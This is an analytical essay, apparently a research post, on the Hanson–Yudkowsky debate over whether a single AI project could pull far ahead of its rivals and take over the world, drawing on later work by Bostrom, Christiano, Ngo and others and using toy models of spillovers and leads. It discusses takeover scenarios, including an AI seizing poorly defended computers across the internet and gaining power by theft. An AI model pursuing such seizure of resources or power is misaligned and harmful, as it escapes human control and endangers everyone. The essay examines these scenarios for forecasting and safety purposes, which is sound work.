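Yudkowsky complained, fairly, that Hanson was moving between saying that no mind could be so much better than a human one and saying that many projects would build such minds at about the same time. An audience member then asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world, and Hanson had no doubt that it could. Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked whether something that size would be enough, and Hanson said it probably would. So Hanson accepted that a machine could be powerful enough to take over, and doubted only that one team could get one long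 before the others.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to download most of what it needed from the internet. As in his pooling example, access to everyone else's knowledge would bring the AI level with its rivals but not far ahead. To overtake them, it would have to learn or invent much faster than all of them combined. The basement scenario still lacks an explanation of why only one project could do that.

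The audience began with 45 people for the motion and 40 against, and ended with 32 for and 33 against, so 20 more people were undecided. Hanson called this a win but said it probably revealed little about him, since people with contrarian positions usually win debates of this kind.

### The exception for brain emulation

Hanson did admit one way a project might gain a large and sudden lead, which was whole-brain emulation. This means scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. He had long thought emulation was more likely than hand-coded AI to succeed first.

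In 2008, Hanson still expected competition to keep the leader in check. He imagined dozens of groups racing to build the first emulation, with the winner perhaps a year ahead. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, argued that a year could be enough, because the winner could choose experts who shared its aims, make millions of copies of them and have the copies develop cheaper emulations. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also expected profit-seeking firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and thought such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal.

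At Jane Street he went further. He said that an almost-right emulation is useless, but one that works is as capable as a person. If computing is already cheap by then, the first team can make many emulations and run them very fast. He compared getting an emulation to work to decoding a signal from aliens and then quickly learning their secrets.

The danger of a sudden takeover by emulations depends on which technology comes last. If it is scanning, Hanson expected a large consortium to form and pay for the final scan. If it is the modeling of brain cells, the breakthrough is harder to foresee, and one team might be alone in making it. If it is computing power, the first emulations will be expensive, and the winner cannot run many of them. Hanson thought the computing case was the most likely, so he still considered a sudden takeover relatively unlikely.

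Yudkowsky said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thought a similar threshold might separate chimpanzees from human scientists, and that the first working AI might cross another. Hanson accepted that emulations had such a threshold but doubted that chimpanzees lacked some crucial piece of architecture.

The concession is consistent with Hanson's view of minds, because an emulation copies the entire content of a human head into a machine at once, so nobody has to collect it piece by piece. The concession also shows that he accepted in principle that one project could suddenly pull ahead. He wanted a specific reason to expect a sharp threshold, and he did not think Yudkowsky had given one for hand-coded AI.

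### Hanson's reply to Bostrom and later position

Nick Bostrom reopened the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought AI was more likely to take minutes to a few years than decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In that case, he argued, a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson replied that he still could not see how one project would gain such an advantage.

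In Hanson's view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and most of those tasks use many separate mental modules. A system that innovates well in every area probably needs thousands of good modules, which is more than a project the size of the early nuclear weapons or rocket programmes could produce. Better software would help the project write still better software, but it would help everyone else too. A project could protect its lead by keeping its work secret, but then it would have nothing to sell to fund its growth.

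Hanson asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who had heard that a powerful thing called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry for himself and waving it about in the town square while everyone bows. In reality, industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

The blacksmith example is a good warning against treating a large collection of abilities as a single object. But the owner of software, unlike the owner of a steel mill, can copy it onto thousands of machines. And a project with one learning method that could produce thousands of modules would not have to build them by hand. Hanson rejected that possibility because he thought that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. So they were again arguing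 about architecture and content.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later, denser version of Hanson's argument from his book about emulations. Hanson replaces the Bond villain with a comic-book super-villain and gives 15 reasons to doubt the plot. One reason returns to the culture threshold. If a small difference in brains was enough to carry humans over it, their dominance is not evidence that better brain designs bring enormous gains.

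One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that Hanson's flat assertions are stronger than the research he cites, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson also says that an AI might win through theft, by taking resources from others and protecting its own, as well as through innovation, but none of his 15 reasons directly addresses theft. The conquistadors gained most of their power by taking it from others, without needing to out-invent the world.

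By 2017 Hanson was comparing advanced AI with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, he argued, smarter. Law, competition, social norms and politics still keep them mostly under control, and he saw no clear reason the same methods would fail with AI unless a single system suddenly became stronger than everyone else. But organisations are made of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. An organisation of AIs might lack those internal checks, so past success in controlling firms and nations is only partly reassuring.

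Hanson's argument against a takeover by one AI is compatible with AIs gradually replacing humans as the main holders of power. He wrote that every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, and that preventing this seemed both very hard and not obviously worth doing.

Hanson held to most of this in a podcast debate in 2024. According to his opponent's account, he judged progress by how many human jobs machines had taken over, and thought AI might need another century to match human abilities in general. He expected that the economy might eventually double every two months, and that the many AIs in it would keep one another in check. His argument about how innovations spread does not depend on this timetable.

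The opponent had a sharper objection to Hanson's claim that it is hard for small parts of the world to outgrow the whole. Apes are part of the world too, and they have been losing their habitat while the human economy grows. Only participants who have something to offer each other grow together. Hanson could reply that people, unlike apes, can copy and trade. That reply holds as long as people have something to offer that AIs cannot supply more cheaply.

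### Did the comparisons cause the disagreement?

Hanson and Yudkowsky would probably still have disagreed if they had exchanged comparisons. Hanson had his own explanation of how humans came to dominate other species, so he could start from that precedent and still expect AI's gains to spread. Yudkowsky could start from the technology industry and still expect one project to get far ahead of its rivals. In 2011 he said the history of technology was full of teams that had done this. Hanson answered that they had done it only on relatively narrow things.

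Hanson's odds also suggest that his confidence came from a belief about how innovation works, which he took from economic research on growth, rather than from the historical record. On the day he put the chance of a sudden takeover below 1%, he gave a chance of one quarter to one half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. If a takeover could happen only after such a break, the chance of one following a break would have to be under 4% if the chance of a break was one quarter, and under 2% if it was one half. Those low figures can't come from the series itself, because they describe what happens when it fails.

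Both men also named facts that would change their expectations. Hanson would take a sudden takeover much more seriously if AI had a sharp threshold like the one for emulations. Yudkowsky said that his scenario would go "out the window" if no machine could think faster than a brain or produce new content faster than civilisation does. Each man's comparison mostly reflected what he already believed about those facts.

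The comparisons influenced where each man placed the burden of proof. Hanson treated AI as one more technology until somebody showed otherwise, and kept asking Yudkowsky to explain why improvements would not spread to others. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to rewrite itself was as new as the first replicator, and was flabbergasted that anyone would compare it with Engelbart's mouse. He also objected that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Nobody in 2008 had a powerful self-improving AI to examine, so these starting points could account for a good part of the difference between 1% and 10%.

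The two comparisons probably also affected what each man overlooked. In the exchange about chimpanzees, Hanson was thinking about competing innovators and passed over the people who could not use the innovations at all. Yudkowsky was thinking about species and answered a question about rival AIs by pointing to the limits of human brains.

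## How far can past cases show which comparison is right?

Hanson and Yudkowsky knew the same history but disagreed about which parts of it AI resembled. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different track records, and nothing about the case itself shows which class to use.

Suppose 100 restaurants opened in a town and 60 of them closed within five years. Ten had owners who had run a restaurant before, and 3 of those closed. Five were on Mill Street, and 4 of those closed. If an experienced owner now opens a restaurant on Mill Street, the chance that it will close within five years is 60%, 30% or 80%, depending on whether we compare it with all the restaurants, those with experienced owners or those on Mill Street. It would be better to look only at experienced owners on Mill Street, but there haven't been any.

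Narrowing a class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them to learn from. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This doesn't help the restaurant owner much, because neither narrow class contains the other, and ten restaurants are hardly enough for reliable statistics.

Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects nearly everyone, though philosophers have usually treated it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should guide the belief. Some theories of probability avoid the problem, but Hájek thinks they are so uninformative that it's unclear why anyone should act on the probabilities. He thinks part of the problem goes away if people treat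 every probability as relative to a class, so that 30% for experienced owners and 80% for Mill Street are both correct. But he concedes that this leaves open which number the owner should act on.

Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*. To estimate one patient's chances, a doctor must first decide which facts about the patient matter.

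### Which class does AI belong to?

AI fits several classes at least as well as the restaurant does, and they suggest very different futures.

| Class | Past cases | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | Many thousands | Others usually copy them, and no inventor has come to rule the world |
| Firms | Many millions | A few dominate an industry, but none has ruled the world |
| Growth modes | Three or four | The first to adopt one gain a lot, but the amount varies greatly |
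| New species | Many millions | Nearly all of them dominate nothing |
| New kinds of mind | One or two | Humans came to dominate the other animals |

The row for new species may be surprising, since the species-level comparison is supposed to be the alarming one. But that comparison is based on a single species, humans, which people chose because it was so unusual, and not on the record of new species in general. A class in which newcomers regularly dominate would have to be limited to species far cleverer than all the others, and humans are the only member of that class.

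The individual-level comparison has a similar weakness. If AI's abilities will be far outside the human range, there are no relevant people to compare it with.

### The outside view and its limits

Hanson's reason for relying on past cases comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. Kahneman once worked with a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, and the team ended up taking eight years.

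In his 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that nearly all writing about the arrival of advanced AI made the team's mistake. Writers imagined in detail how events might unfold and forgot how quickly errors accumulate. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. Hanson thought people would ignore this warning because detailed forecasts let them show off what they know. He expected them to say AI was an exception, as people had said about internet companies during the dotcom boom.

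Kahneman's colleague had a good reference class. The other teams were doing the same kind of job with the same kind of people, and he remembered enough of them to see a pattern, but nobody has a comparable list of earlier AIs.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for projects like the curriculum. In "The Weak Inside View", one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in 2008, he divided forecasting problems by what people know about their causes:

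- **The parts behave predictably.** People can calculate a result that nobody has ever seen. Engineers could plot the course of the first moon rocket before anyone launched it.
- **The problem closely resembles many earlier ones.** If people also tend to be too optimistic about such problems, they do better to expect the usual result than to trust a detailed plan.
- **The underlying causes have changed.** Here the outside view fails, because people only end up arguing about which past cases are similar. The best they can do is think through the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. Yudkowsky called this the weak inside view.

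His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he didn't object to extending the trend to 2015. But human engineers had produced it, and they had always thought at about the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, he was confident that progress would speed up. He wouldn't say by how much, and he acknowledged that it might quickly reach the limits of physics and stop.

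That seems right, but it doesn't support a local takeover. As Hanson said at Jane Street, rival projects would have fast machines too. The weak inside view also has no track record. Yudkowsky wondered how it had done in past clashes with simple extrapolation, and he couldn't think of a case.

He then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth modes did not continue. The question prompted Hanson's estimate of a quarter to a half, which he called only "one or two bits of surprise". (An event with a chance of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a chance of a quarter carries two.) This is a big concession from someone defending the outside view, because it means the pattern might be as likely to fail as to continue. But Hanson did not conclude that Yudkowsky's forecast was any better, and asked to see the analysis behind it.

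### Can anyone choose a class without a theory?

Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's contrast between surface resemblances and deep causes. He thought the real choice was which details to ignore, and that the right answer depended on the question. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length and the weight of its head, while someone deciding whether to hang it on the wall as decoration needs to know its texture and colour. A mask with the same texture and colour would be a good comparison for judging the hammer as decoration, but useless for working out how hard it hits.

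Hanson analyzed the arrival of AI with the concepts that economists use to study growth. Thousands of researchers had tested those concepts over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed many of his concepts himself. Hanson also noted that everything is new to people at some point, and that they always have to understand it with concepts they learned from older things.

Yudkowsky replied that people choose the relevant details by thinking about causes. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long would be very annoying to carry, even though it has little of either. Anyone can see that shape matters too by picturing themselves packing the kit, so they must already have a rough idea of how packing works.

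He made a related point with Socrates, who died after drinking hemlock. Someone could predict his death from the deaths of other people who drank hemlock. A chemist who had never heard of a hemlock poisoning could also predict it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The chemist also relies on past experience, but of molecules. So an event that is new as a whole can still have familiar parts.

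Yudkowsky is right that choosing a class of past cases relies on a theory, even if it is unstated. To group AI with farming and industry, Hanson had to assume that what matters about all three is how growth speeds up and knowledge spreads. Yudkowsky's comparison with the first humans also relies on a theory, since it assumes that the design of the mind is what matters. Chemists had good evidence about how molecules behave, but in 2008 nobody had similar evidence about machines that improve themselves. Hanson's demand for well-tested concepts was therefore reasonable, even though economists had tested theirs on economies in which humans did the thinking.

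### What people mean by "outside view"

By 2021 Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, he listed things he had heard people call outside views, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put one model of when advanced AI would arrive on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

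Kokotajlo mainly complained that people used the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify methods that didn't deserve it. For example, someone might say that the outside view makes an AI takeover unlikely when they mean only that it seems weird. He also quoted someone who said that any attempt to understand an advanced AI takeoff had to use outside-view considerations, because nobody had ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if people had seen many such takeoffs.

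He suggested using more precise words, including "analogy" for a comparison that rests on fewer cases or looser similarities than a reference class does. One of his sample sentences describes a person torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. By his standard, the species-level comparison and the comparison of AI to one very clever person are both analogies.

Some readers thought he went too far. One pointed out that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", which is no reason to give them up. Another agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view made the reasoning sound stronger than it was, but still found the term useful for arguments about patterns rather than mechanisms. That compromise is sensible because it describes how Hanson and Yudkowsky differed without implying that Hanson's few transitions are as informative as a long list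 of curriculum projects.

### Christiano on chimpanzees

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has taken over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual change. Hanson's position has become less relevant partly because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although growth would be much faster than any on record. The pace matters to whether one AI could rule everyone because, if AI becomes more useful gradually, rivals are likely to have systems almost as good as the leader's.

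The rise of humans looks like evidence against Christiano's view, because it was very quick by evolutionary standards. He replies, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution wasn't selecting for that result.

A chimpanzee's success depends very little on technology, science or building up culture. Some simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for it. Evolution also doesn't favour skills just because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. And it works mainly through individuals, who gain very little by passing on their knowledge even if their group gains enormously. When conditions changed and these skills became useful, evolution could start favouring them quite suddenly.

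AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to pick up simple improvements as they go. He adds that in human technology, features that nobody is trying to improve change abruptly all the time. For instance, cars might suddenly become much quieter because their makers switched to electric motors to save fuel. Fuel economy, which the makers were trying to improve, would probably have changed more steadily.

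Ngo, whose "second species" argument draws on the same precedent, tested this reasoning in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. Christiano's argument depends on both claims, and if they were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%. Ngo didn't combine the estimates himself, and he found the claims hard to define precisely.

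One of his doubts concerns how accurately animals copy each other. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about 10 rounds of copying on average. At 95% it lasts for about 20 rounds, and at 99% for about 100. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if evolution had favoured culture all along. A small improvement in AI might have a similarly large effect.

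Ngo also doubts that developers are so much better than evolution at noticing what they are missing. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for years after an influential book criticised an early version. Developers also don't design most of a modern system directly. They set up a training process that adjusts it, and they may not know how to make that process produce the abilities they want. If they train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other skills will follow, they could get sudden jumps for much the same reason evolution did. Ngo called Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

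*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives a different reason for setting the human case aside. Evolution changes genes only once per generation, while each brain starts learning from scratch and takes billions of small learning steps during its life. Most of what it learned is lost when it dies. Once culture let each generation build on the last, a sudden leap was bound to follow. Developers don't train AI in this wasteful way, so Pope considers human evolution "a very bad reference class" for it. His argument is convincing about that bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out others that AI might get past just as suddenly.

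### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in September 2021, in an online discussion that the two men then continued. He agreed that evolution had not been selecting for technology, but thought this made the human case more striking. Evolution had selected human ancestors for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded, as he had against Hanson, that a fairly small change to a mind can open up a huge range of abilities at once, whatever the reason for the change.

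He also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. Developers have different aims from evolution, which shows that AI might develop differently, but not that it will develop smoothly. Yudkowsky thought that in the essay Christiano treated smoothness as the default and then looked for reasons to dismiss every exception.

He denied that having most of a technology means having a proportionate share of its impact. He knew of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way to the moon.

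These are good objections to the idea that gradual progress is inevitable. But the human case shows only that a great leap in ability is possible, and developers may still build useful partial versions first. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that AI would become general while still weaker than the first humans, but he saw no reason to expect several years of steady growth after that.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky saw it as a sharp break with earlier progress. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field previously led by individual programmers, and he didn't expect one in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. This was another reference class problem, about whether AlphaGo belongs with future AI or with neglected problems that suddenly get money.

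Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's view allowed AI to progress either smoothly or in jumps before the decisive system appeared. Christiano said that Yudkowsky therefore shouldn't claim credit for predicting events. But Christiano expected AI to attract trillions of dollars before it could take over, while Yudkowsky thought regulation would block most of the economic gains and that spending on that scale did not fit his model well. Spending on AI has since grown enormously, which fits Christiano's expectation better, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if one system suddenly became much more general than the rest.

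Hanson warned in 2008 that people would make excuses for treating AI as an exception. Christiano's argument is a similar excuse, but for treating the chimpanzees as the exception. It is still worth considering because he names a cause, selection for usefulness, and people can check whether developers select for it.

### What a handful of cases can do

A simple calculation shows how little the transitions between growth modes can say about probability. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often such a transition leaves one small group in control. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance for the next transition at:

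(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Here n is the number of past transitions and s is the number that left a small group in control. Hanson listed four transitions: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If none of them counts as a takeover, the chance is 1 in 6. If the rise of humans counts, because a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone alive, the chance is 1 in 3. Getting below 1%, Hanson's estimate for a sudden takeover by a single AI, would require at least 99 transitions without a takeover. A million firms without a takeover would give the next firm a chance of about one in a million. The rule is crude because it treats all the cases in a class as interchangeable, but switching the class from transitions to firms changes its answer by a factor of more than 100,000.

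Even deciding what counts as a case can be difficult. Kokotajlo searched the past for slower versions of what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, in which output doubles over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before, so this period appears to qualify. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the case disappears if the window moves back a century.

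Past cases are more useful for suggesting causes, some of them measurable. A comment that seems to be by Christiano, on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives an example. Suppose AI can replace human workers, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before AI drew level, it produced only 1/81 as much as humans, so the total grew from about 1 to 2 over those four years, and it more than doubled if human output also grew a little.

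That would barely count as a slow takeoff. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would take the total from 1.5 to 3, and the total would have grown only about 50% in the four years before that. On these assumptions, the takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than threefold a year and slow if it grows less. The comment puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%, up from 30% at the time of the essay.

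The historical cases suggest other things to check. One, from the Neanderthals and the British foragers, is whether those who fall behind can adopt the leader's methods, and whether they do so in time. Another, from the Spanish conquests, is whether a newcomer could win allies in a divided society. A third, from chimpanzees, is whether developers are already selecting for the abilities that would matter most, or might come across them while aiming at something else.

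## What decides whether an innovator pulls away or is caught?

Yudkowsky asked in 2013 why the country that knows the most doesn't keep getting further ahead, if knowledge helps people discover more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what other countries had already worked out. Chimpanzees could adopt nothing from early humans because, as Hanson had pointed out in 2008, useful genes rarely cross between species.

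The two men agreed on why China catches up and chimpanzees don't, but disagreed about whether a lagging AI project would be more like China or the chimpanzees. Spillovers explain much of the difference, but both thought other causes mattered too.

### The causes that Hanson and Yudkowsky listed

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next generation of a lawn mower or mobile phone. He listed factors that affect how far the best product leads the others. Yudkowsky suggested more, and Hanson added many of them. The table sorts most of these factors under five causes.

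| Cause | What widens the gap | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Competitors use very different designs, or the law stops them sharing | Information leaks, or competitors share standards or values |
| Lumpiness | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Quality depends on many small choices |
| Reinvestment | Winning once makes it easier to win again, and a competitor's output quickly improves its own methods | Successful competitors split into several different ones |
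| Dependence on others | One competitor can cheaply seize a valuable resource and defend it | Firms buy from one another, agree to share the proceeds or face antitrust action |
| Initial gap | Competitors start with very unequal resources | Competitors start with similar resources |

Shared values matter because they affect what people will tell each other. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than an AI project would be to share a breakthrough with a rival that had different aims. People also share less when they think the first to finish will take everything.

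The number of competitors has two opposite effects, so it doesn't fit neatly into the table. Hanson noted that with more competitors, the best one is less far ahead of the second but further ahead of the average. Suppose quality scores fall at random between 0 and 100. With four competitors, the best scores 80 on average and the runner-up 60. With 19, the best scores 95 and the runner-up 90. The leader's margin over the runner-up shrinks from 20 points to 5, while its margin over the average competitor, who scores 50 in both cases, grows from 30 to 45. More competitors therefore make it harder for one AI to rule the others, but they leave the typical competitor further behind the leader.

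Seizing a resource keeps it from rivals, whereas many people can use the same idea at once. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defends them against other AIs. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, raises a similar possibility in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would be far richer than all the others. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of these resources or only about its existing share.

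Hanson also listed sensitivity to quality, which determines how much a given gap matters. A lawn mower that is 2% better may win a few extra customers, while a sprinter who is 2% faster wins nearly every race.

These factors don't determine how a winner would behave. Yudkowsky objected when Hanson seemed to treat a dominant position as unfriendly in itself, arguing that a mind more powerful than any other might still leave people alone.

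### Does progress come in a few big steps?

Hanson calls innovation lumpy when a few large advances account for much of the progress. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation usually isn't lumpy. In every academic field, the most cited papers collect a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives of each period since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total. Big insights also need many small ones, as he had said of Engelbart's tools, and this spreads out their effect.

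Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but he thought computing had produced similar lumps for 70 years. He said examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

This is decent evidence that whole fields advance smoothly, but weaker evidence about how far one project leads another. A chart of the best locomotives doesn't show how far each maker was ahead of the next. Citations only cover published work, so they miss ideas that a project keeps secret. A modest improvement can also decide a close race. If two projects are 1% apart and the one behind finds a 10% improvement, it moves about 9% ahead.

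Smooth progress can be fast, too, and AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than Hanson expected.

Lumpiness also affects how easily others can copy the leader. One reader of Hanson's 2008 list doubted that information was leaking more easily, and said Google's method of ranking web pages had not leaked. Another replied that Google had published the main idea in a patent, though not many of the details. Rivals who read the patent can catch up quickly if most of the value is in the main idea, but if it is in the details, they have to rediscover them one by one or hire people who know them.

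So a big insight may be easier for one team to monopolise at first, but it is also easier for everyone else to copy in one go once it gets out. If a team did find thousands of small insights by itself, its rivals would struggle to copy them all. Hanson's argument mostly leaves out both points.

Yudkowsky's view didn't require a single enormous insight either, because small steps can add up to a huge lead if each makes the next more likely and the rival never takes the first. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to a cascade of improvements. Modelling other individuals may have led to better self-modelling and eventually to language, which made politics possible and increased the rewards for outwitting others. He compared the process to falling up a flight of stairs, and admitted that nobody can tell the true order of the steps from fossils.

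### Two extreme scenarios

In 2013 Yudkowsky combined these causes into two scenarios, which he called extremely local and extremely global.

In the local scenario, AI designs differ so much that an AI can relearn something from the original data more easily than it can take over what another AI has learned. Only a few projects lead, and they publish little. One of them finds a basic algorithmic improvement that pushes k above 1, as in the reactor comparison. Its AI can spread onto more and more hardware while still pursuing a single set of goals. Late in the process, its abilities rise sharply. A rival only seven days behind is so much weaker that the leader can shut it down or limit its growth. The result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

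In the global scenario, a few techniques work so well that most of the variety in AI designs disappears. A great many AIs become similar enough to trade skills and pieces of code. Each gets nearly all its improvements from the others or from published research, so the AI economy grows very fast, but no part of it could grow that fast alone. A very large AI has to split into pieces with their own goals because its parts can't exchange information quickly enough.

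Secrets are rare in this scenario because selling an innovation pays better than keeping it, just as Stephen King does better by selling a novel to many readers than by being its only reader. By the time one project has solved 90% of a hard problem, another has solved 88%. There is plenty of trade and nobody is in charge. Yudkowsky didn't think this outcome was necessarily good.

He leaned toward the local scenario, mainly because he expected reinvestment to bring enormous gains. In a version that even he considered too extreme, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds. A rival is unlikely to find the trick in that time. The Stephen King argument also fails, because no buyer could offer as much as the discoverer would gain by keeping quiet and taking over the world.

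The five-second case shows that large enough returns outweigh every other cause, but not that real returns are anywhere near that large. If the trick took five months to work, rivals would have time to steal it, find it themselves or hire someone who knew it.

Yudkowsky had also moved a little toward Hanson. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this helped persuade him that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable". He thought the question might even be close enough for policy to decide it, for example if funders gave one well-intentioned project a big enough advantage over its competitors.

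He pointed out that the conditions in each scenario don't have to occur together. For instance, AIs might be similar enough to swap code but belong to governments that forbid it.

### How spillovers limit a lead

A simple model, made up here as an illustration, shows how much can depend on spillovers. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. When the two are level, x is 0, and when the leader is about 2.7 times as capable, x is 1. Let d be the leader's extra growth rate and s the rate at which spillovers close the gap. Then:

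dx/dt = d − sx

The gap grows until x reaches d/s, where the two terms on the right are equal. Suppose the competitors start level and d is 1 a year, so that without spillovers the leader's advantage would multiply by 2.7 every year. The table shows the resulting ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

| Spillover rate (s, per year) | After 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
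| 2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 51 | about 22,000 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 148 | no limit |

The leader has the same growth advantage in every row, but its final position ranges from a modest edge to total superiority. The last two rows are almost identical after one year, so early results can be a poor guide to how a race ends.

As long as d is above zero, the lead never quite disappears, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower can get close by copying, but to overtake the innovator it has to grow faster by its own efforts.

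In the long run, the initial gap matters much less than s. Suppose a leader starts ten times as capable as the others but has no growth advantage. After a year it is only 1.4 times as capable if s is 2, about eight times if s is 0.1, and still ten times if s is 0. A big head start is therefore most dangerous if others can't copy the leader, or if the leader can do something decisive with it right away.

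*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to study what would happen if the country leading in AI paused development. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. These assumptions imply that spillovers close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Catching up takes longer than six months because spillovers shrink as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, since it could do more of the research itself.

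Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81% is not a measurement. The more useful result is that the size of a lead depends on how it is measured. If both countries pause for two years but keep adding computers, the gap in capability stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months to less than six.

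### What is a seven-day lead worth?

A second made-up illustration uses Yudkowsky's rival who is seven days behind. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one a week later than the other, and capability doubles every D days. The leader is then 2^(7/D) times as capable as its rival. If D is a year, this is about 1.01, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If D is a week, the leader is twice as capable, and if D is a day, it is 128 times as capable.

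The formula assumes that the rival stays exactly a week behind, but whether it does depends on why growth speeds up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) corrects its author's earlier argument on this point. That argument confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time.

If two projects each rely entirely on their own discoveries, they are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources that both projects can use, its lead in capability grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks sharply.

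How much a week's lead matters depends on whether the rival speeds up at the same time as the leader. Suppose a project's capability doubles once a year until it passes some threshold, and once a day after that. If each project has to reach the threshold by itself, the leader gets seven days of fast growth alone and is 128 times as capable as its rival when the rival reaches the threshold. If somebody publishes the method and both projects speed up on the same day, the leader stays about 1% ahead in capability, and its lead in time falls from a week to 28 minutes.

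The review's author still thinks one project might gain a decisive advantage. He guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation.

A doubling time of one day is also an extreme assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how much AI might speed up progress by improving its own software. It gives about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 10% chance of fitting at least ten years into four months or less. In the second case, progress would be at least 30 times as fast as usual, so a one-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. That lead is large, but far smaller than the most dramatic scenarios require.

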